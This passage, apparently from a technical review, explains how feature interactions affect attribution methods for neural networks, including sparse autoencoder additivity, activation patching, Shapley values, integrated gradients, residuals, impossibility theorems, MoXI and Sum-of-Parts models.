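Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked whether the effects of these features on the model's output are additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and kept or removed different subsets of them. The activation with only the features in S kept is

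h(S) = h₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S

where dᵢ is a feature's direction, zᵢ is its strength, and h₀ is everything else in the activation. The features simply add up at this point, but the later layers can make them interact.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which the team sampled 384 per prompt. They fitted an additive model to 256 of these subsets and tested it on the other 128. The output was usually a difference between two logits, such as those for the correct and incorrect forms of a verb. The table gives the median percentage of variance, over 1,000 prompts, that the additive model failed to predict.

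| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Matching verb to subject | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The median share of variance that the additive model left unexplained was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task that the team tried. Almost any nonlinear network would leave some variance unexplained, so the size of these figures is more informative than their sign. In these late layers, the additive model explained more than 90% of the variance in a typical prompt.

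Earlier layers were less additive. In Mistral-7B, the unexplained share for recalling a fact was 26.6% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, this share was lower in the latest layer than in the earliest. Changes to a late layer pass through fewer nonlinear steps before the output, which probably explains part of the trend.

Butler and colleagues found the opposite trend for attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. They switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions among heads accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in later layers than in earlier ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the opposite trends. For example, Butler and colleagues switched off heads in three layers at once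 and measured accuracy rather than a logit.

The number of features, 16, also affects the result. In a smaller Gemma model, the unexplained share for comparing numbers rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20. The low figures in the table may therefore not hold for hundreds of features.

### Adding pairs

Ma and colleagues next added a term for every pair of features, which increased the number of fitted coefficients from 17 to 137. They scored each model on how well it ranked the unseen subsets by output, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Adding pairs raised the average score from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of main model and task. Replacing the 120 pair terms with terms for 120 randomly chosen triples gave worse rankings in every case, so the improvement did not come just from having more coefficients.

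A harder test used steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The team took 16 directions published by other researchers for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. Accounting for pairs of directions raised the rank agreement from 0.587 to 0.779 and cut the unexplained variance from 64% to 39%.

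The benefit of the pair terms varied by subject. Rank agreement rose from 0.317 to 0.713 for chemistry questions but fell from 0.506 to 0.416 for law questions. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the pair terms may have fitted quirks of a few of them. The output was also accuracy rather than a logit, and using accuracy can itself create interactions.

### Mixing the features

The low unexplained shares could mean that the later layers are close to linear for any small change to the activations, or that autoencoder features are unusually additive. To find out which, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures had the same sum as the originals and covered the same space of possible activations, and Ma and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged.

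Here is a small example with three contributions a, b and c. The mixtures could be

- −a/3 + 2b/3 + 2c/3
- 2a/3 − b/3 + 2c/3
- 2a/3 + 2b/3 − c/3

which also sum to a + b + c. Suppose the network's output is the amount of a plus the amount of b plus the amount of c, with negative amounts counted as zero.

| Number kept | Output with the original contributions | Output with the mixtures |
|---|---|---|
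| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 4/3 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 3 | 3 |

The original contributions are additive, since each adds 1 in every context. A mixture adds 4/3 on its own, 2/3 when one other mixture is present, and 1 when both others are present. The network is the same in both columns, so the interactions come entirely from how the features are defined.

In the language models, the autoencoder features left less variance unexplained than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For matching verb to subject in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 2.2% with the autoencoder features and 12.0% with the mixtures. For comparing numbers in the same model, the shares were almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%. The low shares therefore come partly from the autoencoder features and not only from the later layers. The difference may arise because mixtures can contain negative amounts of a feature, which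 may produce activations that the later layers rarely receive.

### Patching one component

Researchers often use activation patching to decide which components of a language model matter for a task. They run the model on a normal prompt, replace one component's output with its output on an altered prompt, and record how the answer changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that this measurement includes an interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

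The effect can be measured in two directions:

- removal effect = v(all normal) − v(component altered, rest normal)
- restoration effect = v(component normal, rest altered) − v(all altered)

The effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction, which is the second difference between the component and everything else. Oh's in-context and standalone effects come from the same comparison, applied to input features.

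The team's main example is naming the person who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The output is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the wrong one. The altered prompts used new names, with none repeated. The table shows results for four of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Interaction | Removal effect |
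|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L8H6 | Steers other heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Head L9H9 has the largest restoration effect of any head but only the twelfth-largest removal effect. L5H5 has almost no effect by itself, because detecting a repeated name helps only if later heads use the information. Ranking heads by either measure alone would therefore miss some important ones.

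Vaidvanathan and colleagues also worked out when the interaction is small. Its size is at most

(change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (greatest curvature of the later layers)

The first two factors are small when the altered prompts differ little from the originals. On verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, the two measures ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the task with names, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it replaced all the names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 when all the names were replaced.

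This may also explain why the interactions here look much larger than those among autoencoder features. Ma and colleagues removed 16 features at one layer and left the rest of the activation unchanged, whereas a new prompt changes activations throughout the model.

### Patching several components together

The single-component effects need not add up either. For a set C of components,

joint effect of C = sum of the removal effects + sum of the cross-interactions

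where there is one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For two components, it is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, so, as in PredDiff, a positive value means redundancy.

GPT-2 small's early MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each word separately, overlap in function. On a task of completing a range of years, replacing one MLP's output with its average on altered prompts lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to another lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

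The interaction can also be negative. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit that performs the task with names. Patching all 26 lowered the score by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also patched, so their cross-interaction with the circuit was −2.52.

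## What additive attribution methods do with interactions

An attribution method that gives each feature one score still has to do something with the interactions. Most methods add them to the scores of the features that take part, and they differ in how they divide them up. The function

f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

shows this with little arithmetic. Take the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0). Feature 1 adds 1 in every context. Features 2 and 3 add nothing unless both are present, and then they add 2 together. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), used this function as an example of what Shapley values miss.

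### Three methods on one function

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value. Replacing x₁ lowers the output from 3 to 2, so x₁ gets a score of 1. Replacing either x₂ or x₃ lowers the output from 3 to 1, so each gets a score of 2. Occlusion therefore counts the interaction between x₂ and x₃ twice, once in each feature's score.

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Feature 2 adds 0 if it comes before feature 3 and 2 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so feature 2 gets a score of 1.

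Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2x₃. At a fraction α of the way along the line, every feature equals α, so the slope is 2α. Its average over the line is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley value and integrated gradients both split the interaction equally, so they give f the same scores as x₁ + x₂ + x₃. But removing x₂ alone lowers f by 2, not 1. The next table uses the sum of the scores to predict the output for every mask.

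| Features kept | Output of f | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 3 |

The prediction is off by 1 whenever exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is present. Occlusion's scores correctly give the effect of removing any single feature, but removing x₂ and x₃ together lowers the output by 2, while their scores add up to 4.

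### Equal shares for any number of features

The Shapley value splits larger interactions equally too. If I(S) is the Harsanyi dividend of a set S, then

φᵢ = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains i

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, advise newcomers to start from this formula instead of the usual average over contexts. The formula holds because a set's dividend appears only when its last member is added, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last.

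The earlier photo with a wheel, a frame, a saddle and a pram hood had four nonzero dividends: 2 for the wheel and frame; 1 for the wheel, frame and saddle; −5 for the wheel, frame and hood; and 4 for all four patches.

| Patch | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2/2 + 1/3 − 5/3 + 4/4 = 2/3 | 2 |
| Frame | 2/2 + 1/3 − 5/3 + 4/4 = 2/3 | 2 |
| Saddle | 1/3 + 4/4 = 4/3 | 5 |
| Hood | −5/3 + 4/4 = −2/3 | −1 |
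| Total | 2 | 8 |

The Shapley values sum to the logit of 2. The wheel's value of 2/3 combines four interactions, one of them negative. A reader can't tell from this value that the wheel adds nothing without the frame, 3 with the frame and saddle, and −3 with the frame and hood.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among its members because of the four requirements that uniquely determine it. The scores must satisfy completeness, a feature that never changes the output must get zero, interchangeable features must get equal scores, and the scores for the sum of two functions must be the sums of the scores for each. Any set of masked outputs is a sum of dividends, so the last requirement allows each dividend to be split separately. Removing any member removes the whole dividend, so the members are interchangeable and must get equal shares.

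### Fourteen methods as sharing rules

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) showed that many other methods can also be written as rules for dividing interactions among features. They start from the network's Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of terms such as 3x₁²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are changes from the baseline. They proved that the terms containing all the features in a set and no others add up to that set's Harsanyi dividend. Each method gives each feature some fraction of every term.

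Six of the methods pass scores back through the network one layer at a time: two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two versions of DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, and Deep Taylor. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and prediction difference averages occlusion over many replacement values.

| What happens to the interaction within a set of features | Methods |
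|---|---|
| Each member gets an equal share | Shapley value, DeepSHAP |
| Each member's share depends on its power in each term | Integrated gradients, expected gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale |
| As above, but members that push a unit up and members that push it down get half each | DeepLIFT RevealCancel |
| Each member gets the whole amount | Occlusion of single features, prediction difference |
| Every pixel in a patch gets the whole amount if any pixel in the patch is a member | Occlusion of patches |
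| Some of it goes to features outside the set | LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| The method leaves it out | Gradient × input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |

For the term x₁²x₂x₃², the Shapley value gives each feature a third. Integrated gradients divides the term in proportion to the features' powers, giving two fifths each to x₁ and x₃ and one fifth to x₂. The two methods agreed on 2x₂x₃ only because both features have the same power in that term.

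Deng and colleagues proposed that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, give no part of a term to features outside it, and allocate each term exactly once. The six methods in the first three rows of the table meet all three conditions, but Deng and colleagues added that this does not make a method ideal.

The last row needs a caveat, because gradient × input does include the interaction and counts it twice. The method multiplies each feature's slope by its value, which gives 1, 2 and 2 for x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the same as occlusion. The slope for x₂ is 2 at the real input because x₃ is already on, while at the baseline the three slopes are 1, 0 and 0. The method leaves interactions out only in the sense that it ignores the higher-order terms of a series expanded around the real input.

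The proofs also assume a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Deng and colleagues suggest replacing ReLU with SoftPlus to get an idea of how ReLU networks behave. For five of the six layer-by-layer methods, all except LRP-ε, they proved the rule only for the step from one unit to the layer below. A network has many such steps, and the result does not show how these steps together divide an interaction between pixels.

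In a numerical check on a small digit classifier with smooth units, first- and second-order terms reproduced the scores of seven methods with errors of at most 2.7%. The baseline was the input plus random noise. If the noise was small, higher-order terms would hardly matter, so the result is little evidence that the first two orders would suffice for a distant baseline such as a black image.

Attribution methods disagree partly because they use different rules to divide an interaction among features. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement comes from other choices, such as the baseline.

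### Dividing an interaction along a path

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) argues that splitting an interaction equally between features is biased. Its example is x₁x₂² + x₃, where all three features go from 0 to 1. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ adds 1 to the output, and the Shapley value gives each of them half. Along the straight path from 0 to 1, however, the slope for x₁ is x₂², which averages 1/3, and the slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which averages 2/3.

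One method splits each feature's change into m steps, treats each step as a separate player, computes the steps' Shapley values for each interaction, and adds up the values for each feature. With m = 1, the features get equal shares of an interaction. With m = 50, the shares in one example are 0.333 and 0.667. For smooth functions, the shares provably converge to those computed along the path as the steps get smaller.

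Belahcen and Mussard call the split of 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth, but it is just what their own method converges to. If every feature is either 0 or 1, x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ have identical outputs, so masked outputs alone give no basis for favouring x₂. Whether the function's values between 0 and 1 should affect the shares depends on what the explanation is for. Those values may matter to someone who can change a feature gradually, but they have no clear meaning for a word that is either in a sentence or not.

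In practice, the choice between path-based scores and equal shares often makes little difference. For 138 loan applicants, each paired with a changed version that a model would accept, the two rules ranked the changed features differently in 17 cases. When pixels were changed in the order each rule ranked them to turn a picture of a 1 into a 7, the probability of "7" reached 0.5 after four pixels with path-based scores and five with equal shares. Both rules needed six pixels to reach 0.9.

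Equal splitting and the path-based rule differed most strikingly in a model of heart disease. An interaction among cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram measurement had a value of 0.0103. Equal splitting assigned 0.0034 of this to cholesterol, while the path-based rule assigned it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard treat the positive share as an error that could mislead a doctor. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one small interaction in a comparison of two chosen patients. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, whose output jumps at thresholds, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

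### What equal shares leave out

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) objected to equal shares themselves in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They began with the requirement that a feature's score for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each function. Without this requirement, a method could divide the output equally among all features that have any effect. For x₁ + 10x₂ at (1, 1), both features would then score 5.5, and a user could not tell from the scores which one matters more.

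They argued that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for products. If a model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero, removing any feature makes the expected output zero. The only nonzero dividend therefore belongs to the full set, and every feature scores f(x)/d whatever its value. At (10, 1, 0.1), the product is 1 and each feature scores 1/3, but raising the first feature by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the third by 1 adds 10.

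The equal scores depend on the baseline, and with (1, 1, 1) the features would not all score the same. Equal scores are reasonable if the question is only what happens when a feature goes to zero, since the product becomes zero whichever feature it is. But they mislead someone who wants to know which feature to change a little.

A score of zero can also mislead. *Shapley Residuals* gives the example of an admissions rule that admits applicants when g + d − 2gd is above zero, where g is −1 for male applicants and 1 for others, and d is 1 for the first department and −1 for the second. A woman who applies to the first department gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero and are independent, her gender has a Shapley value of 0 because its separate effect of 1 is cancelled by its half of the interaction, which is −1.

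### Measuring the loss with residuals

Kumar and colleagues designed the Shapley residual to warn users about such cases. It starts from every possible step that adds one feature to a mask. For feature i, the method

1. lists i's contribution at each step that adds i, and zero at every step that adds another feature
2. finds the function of the masks, vᵢ, whose own changes at these steps come closest to the list by least squares
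3. takes vᵢ(all) − vᵢ(none) as the Shapley value, and whatever the fit fails to match as the residual.

With two features, the residual is half the size of the second difference. The wheel scored 2 in all three bicycle networks, but its residual has size 1 in the synergy and redundancy networks and 0 in the additive one. The size does not distinguish synergy from redundancy, but the signs of the individual entries do.

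Kumar and colleagues proved that all the residuals are zero if and only if the masked outputs are additive. For the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residual of x₁ is zero, while those of x₂ and x₃ are nonzero but sum to zero, which shows that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

A full residual is far longer than the explanation it accompanies, covering 12 steps for three features and more than 10 million for 20. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues reduced each residual to a single number, its size relative to the feature's contributions. A user can tell from that number when to distrust a score, but not which other features are responsible.

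### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attribution scores can answer simple questions about a model, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. In their test, the user sees only the scores for one input and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows as one feature varies within a small range around its real value and the others stay fixed.

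A test's specificity is its chance of recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is its chance of recognising the second. Both refer to the worst case over all models that show the behaviour in question. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The conditions are that

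- the method is complete and linear, where "linear" means that in an additive model each feature gets the score it would get by itself
- the feature can take a continuous range of values, and the baseline lies outside the small range at least some of the time
- the possible models include ones that show either behaviour within the small range and are piecewise linear outside it.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first condition, and reasonably large ReLU networks meet the third.

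Two models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is f = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 1 at the input. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. But raising x to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can always build such a pair, because a flexible model's output can vary between the baseline and the input in a way that produces any score.

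These two models have no interactions, so the theorem is not evidence that interactions make the scores unreliable. The scores compare the input with a distant baseline, but the user is asking about nearby values. Kumar and colleagues gave a similar example in 2020, the function 2 − (x − 1)² with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 its Shapley value is 2, yet the output falls if x moves in either direction.

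SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How often the scores mislead

A worst case over all models may be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They proved that for functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and under a condition on the baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign in more than a quarter of cases.

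They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase than after a decrease, and whether it varied more than usual. They then tried to predict both results from the scores.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods performed at about chance. The image tests used 10 individual pixels per image, and each pixel has so little influence that its effect may be hard to predict from any score. Patches might give different results.

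Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To check whether ten watermark pixels affect an X-ray model, one can change them and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the input does, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A gradient takes less computation and works perfectly if the change is small enough.

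### Dividing an output and predicting a change

People defend additive scores as answers to a different question. Kumar and colleagues themselves wrote in 2020 that Shapley values can be read as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. In the three-feature example, this means dividing a difference of 3 among the features. Features 2 and 3 produce 2 of it together and neither produces anything alone, so giving each of them 1 is hard to improve on.

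Two business partners might split their profit in the same way. If neither can earn anything alone, paying each of them half is fair. The firm would still lose all its profit if either left, so a partner's share doesn't predict the loss from that partner leaving.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, agree that equal scores for the three features in x₁ + 2x₂x₃ make sense as shares of the change in the prediction. But they object that the scores don't reflect the model's behaviour, because changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. They prefer to score x₂ and x₃ together.

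This defence seems right, but a feature's share of one output does not generally predict the output for another input. Shares correctly predict the effect of removing features only when the masked outputs are additive.

People still infer from near-zero attributions that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. In the admissions example, someone who interpreted the values this way would conclude that the admissions rule doesn't discriminate by gender. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use.

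This defence also has a practical difficulty, because a fair division needs a baseline and the average output may be a value that no real case produces. An applicant who asks why a loan was refused probably wants a comparison with a particular successful applicant, not with the average score of everyone in the data.

### When the scores recover an additive model

If a model is additive, f = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), and removed features are replaced with fixed baseline values, the Shapley value of feature i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus fᵢ at the baseline. Plotting this value against xᵢ for many inputs therefore traces fᵢ exactly, up to a constant. Averaging over replacement values drawn from the data changes only the constant, as long as the draws don't depend on the values of the remaining features.

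According to Enouen and Liu, Bordt and von Luxburg worked out this correspondence between Shapley scores and additive models for independent features in 2023. Enouen and Liu extended it to correlated features, where it becomes more complicated. SHAP's original definition averages the output given the remaining features, so each remaining feature also counts as evidence about the missing ones.

Kumar and colleagues give a simple case in *Shapley Residuals*. The model is x₁ + 3x₂, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is α. At the input (1, 1), the scores are 1 + α and 3 − α. With no correlation they are 1 and 3, matching the coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9 they are 1.9 and 2.1, so the features look almost equally important although the model has not changed. The model has no interaction, but the correlation creates strong redundancy in the masked outputs,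 which are 0 with neither feature, 3.7 with only x₁, 3.9 with only x₂ and 4 with both.

Enouen and Liu proved that SHAP scores uniquely identify which model in a given class produced them only if the class has no interactions, including those that come from correlated data. Otherwise, two models that behave differently can have the same scores.

From this they derived a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data or to imitate the network. If the additive model is as accurate as the network, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy for that task. If it is much less accurate, either it was poorly trained or SHAP is not an adequate explanation. Their method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model on masked outputs, so a single run also returns the model's Shapley values.

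The check is useful but can be too easy to pass. Two models can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. In Hessel and Lee's example, a classifier gave all the same answers after losing interactions that accounted for a third of its variance. Training the additive model to imitate the network's logits is a stricter test. Enouen and Liu also proved that SHAP can fail on additive models when features are correlated. The model x₁ + 3x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 would pass the check perfectly, but its SHAP scores would still suggest that the two features matter about equally.

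Enouen and Liu note that for many tabular datasets, models with terms only for single features, or for single features and pairs, are as accurate as any other model. But they found a large gap between additive models and deep networks on a bird photo classification task, and they consider the gap very large in image and language tasks generally.

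## Explanations and models that score groups of features

Researchers have tried two ways to address the limits of single-feature scores. Some keep the network and explain its output with groups of features, so features that act together can share a score. Others build a model whose output is a sum over known parts, as BagNets do with small patches, but try to lose less accuracy than BagNets.

### Adding patches one at a time

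Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, presented MoXI, a method that looks for a small group of patches that makes an image classifier confident. It starts from a blank image and repeatedly adds the patch b with the highest value of

( v(b) − v(none) ) + ( v(S with b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(none) )

where S is the set of patches already visible and v is the probability of the class. The first bracket is the patch's contribution on a blank background, and the second is its interaction with S. Most of the terms cancel, leaving v(S with b) − v(S). MoXI therefore just tries every remaining patch and keeps the one that raises the probability most.

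Dividing a photo into a 14 by 14 grid gives 196 patches. Computing exact Shapley values for them requires the network's output for all 2¹⁹⁶ masks, or about 10⁵⁹. MoXI needs at most 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs, because it measures each contribution in a single context instead of averaging over all contexts. It stops once the network picks the right class, which took a median of six patches, or about 1,200 runs. MoXI took an average of 0.6 seconds per photo, compared with 17.9 seconds for Shapley values estimated from 200 random samples.

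The interaction matters, for example, when an image contains the digits 8, 8, 3 and 1 and the score is the sum of the different digits visible, which is 12 for the whole image. On a blank background, each 8 adds 8. The Shapley value of each 8 is 4, because the two split the 8 points equally, while the 3 and the 1 have values of 3 and 1. Ranking the digits by either measure puts both 8s first, so the score after two digits is still 8. MoXI skips the second 8, which adds nothing, and reaches 11 after two digits and 12 after three. When Sumiyasu and colleagues trained a network on images like this, the digits that MoXI chose gave higher accuracy than those chosen by either ranking.

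A reverse version of MoXI starts from the full photo and removes the patch whose absence lowers the probability most. The team tested both versions on 1,000 photos that a small vision transformer had classified correctly. They compared MoXI with Shapley values, Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers.

With 4% of the patches visible, the network classified 90% of the photos correctly when the patches were chosen using MoXI, 25% using Shapley values, 4% using attention rollout and 2% using Grad-CAM. Hiding the 10% of patches chosen using MoXI's reverse version lowered accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% when the hidden patches were chosen using Grad-CAM or attention rollout.

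### How far the tests favour MoXI

These tests heavily favour MoXI because it chooses patches by how much they raise the probability of the correct class, and the insertion test then checks whether the same network, given the same masked images, predicts that class. Shapley values average over contexts of every size and are not designed to find the best eight patches. The gap between 90% and 25% shows that averaged scores are a poor way to choose a small sufficient set, but not that MoXI better describes how the network handles the whole photo.

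A fairer comparison is with a version of MoXI that ranks patches only by their effect on a blank background, because the two versions differ only in whether they account for the patches already chosen. Accuracy rose faster with the full version. Sumiyasu and colleagues also disturbed the chosen patches with noise or fog instead of removing them. Accuracy still fell fastest for MoXI's patches, although MoXI had not used these disturbances to choose them. Attention rollout did slightly better than MoXI when the changes to the patches were adversarial.

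MoXI did less well in the H-Sets experiments, where DeepLIFT beat it on all four ImageNet networks without accounting for interactions.

MoXI can also miss interactions because it adds one patch at a time. If a score stays at 0 until a wheel, a frame and a saddle are all visible, none of the three raises it alone, so MoXI has no basis for adding any of them first. The reverse version, which removes one patch at a time, can miss interactions when either of two wheels is enough to keep the score high. Removing one wheel then changes nothing, and the method may never test removing both.

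### How many groups an exact sum needs

If a model's output is a sum over groups, how many groups does it take to match a function with interactions? You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied this with a measure called the insertion error. For a set S of visible features, it is

| v(S) − v(none) − (sum of the scores of all groups that lie entirely inside S) |

The total insertion error adds this up over every possible S.

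For the earlier function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1 have a total error of 4, the lowest possible for single-feature scores. Such scores are additive, so their errors on the four masks of a second difference must sum to at least the size of that difference. The second difference for x₂ and x₃ is 2 whether x₁ is visible or not, so the total error must be at least 4. If x₁ forms one group with a score of 1, and x₂ and x₃ form another with a score of 2, the total error is 0.

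You and colleagues then took d features, each 0 or 1, and divided them into three equal sets A, B and C. Their test function is

(product of all features in A and B) + (product of all features in B and C)

A linear program gives a proven lower bound on the total insertion error of any single-feature scores. The program was solved for up to 20 features, and an exponential curve was fitted to the results. The exponential growth is therefore a conjecture based on these computations, not a proven result.

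A short calculation confirms the growth in total error for this function, but the growth is less alarming because the average error per mask shrinks as features are added. Take one feature from A and one from B. When the rest of A and B is visible, their second difference is 1, whichever features of C are visible. Since C has 2^(d/3) subsets, the total error is at least 2^(d/3). Scoring every feature 0 explains nothing, but it gives a total of 2 × 2^(d/3), which is at most twice the best possible. For 18 features, the best total is therefore between 64 and 128, spread over 262,144 masks. The average shrinks because the function is 0 on nearly every mask.

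You et al. describe the features in such a function as correlated, but the result is about features that the function multiplies together. Those features interact even if they are statistically independent.

They also proved that a polynomial with m terms, each using a different set of features, needs at most m groups for zero error. Each term's features form a group, and the term's value is the group's score. These scores are the Harsanyi dividends, which already reproduce the output for every mask. The theorem is useful only when few dividends matter and someone can find the right sets. The four-patch bicycle photo would need four overlapping groups, with scores of 2, 1, −5 and 4.

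### A classifier that adds up groups

The model that You and colleagues built, also called Sum-of-Parts, turns an existing network into a sum over groups. A trained attention module forms up to 20 groups from the input, each containing 20% of the patches or words. The original network, left unchanged, processes each group separately with everything else masked. A second module then gives each group a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum.

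They tested it on ImageNet photos with outlined objects (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid) and questions about a passage of text (MultiRC). For comparison, they ran the original network on only the 20% of features that an existing attribution method scored highest. FRESH does the same using the network's own attention scores. Lower values are better in every column.

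| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full input | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| Top 20% by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| Top 20% by LIME | 32.7% | 0.049 | 47.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | not tested | 38.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | not tested | not tested |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the models that add up parts, tying with one other method on MultiRC. But its error on the photos and the maps was nearly three times the original network's. The theorem about zero error does not rule this out, because it assumes a known polynomial and the right groups.

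Sum-of-Parts owes some of its advantage over SHAP and LIME to using more of the input, since it had up to 20 groups and they had one. Its accuracy levelled off at five groups. With two groups, its error on photos was 6 points higher than with five, which would make it about 33%, no better than LIME's error with one group.

The sum is exact, but changing one part of a photo can still change the score of a group elsewhere, because the first module chooses the groups based on the whole input and the second sets the weights based on all the groups. To check that the choice of groups wasn't already determining the class, You and colleagues trained other networks to predict the class from the groups' shapes alone. A convolutional network's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance. A linear model reached 2.6%, so the shapes carry a little information about the class.

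You et al. also questioned the deletion test, one of the standard tests. It gives a better score when a model's confidence drops sharply after its top features are removed, which favours models that rely on few features. In their example, a model that uses only one of several flowers in a picture loses all its confidence when that flower is removed. A model that averages over all the flowers loses only a little, but its explanation may be just as accurate.

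### Terms that change with context

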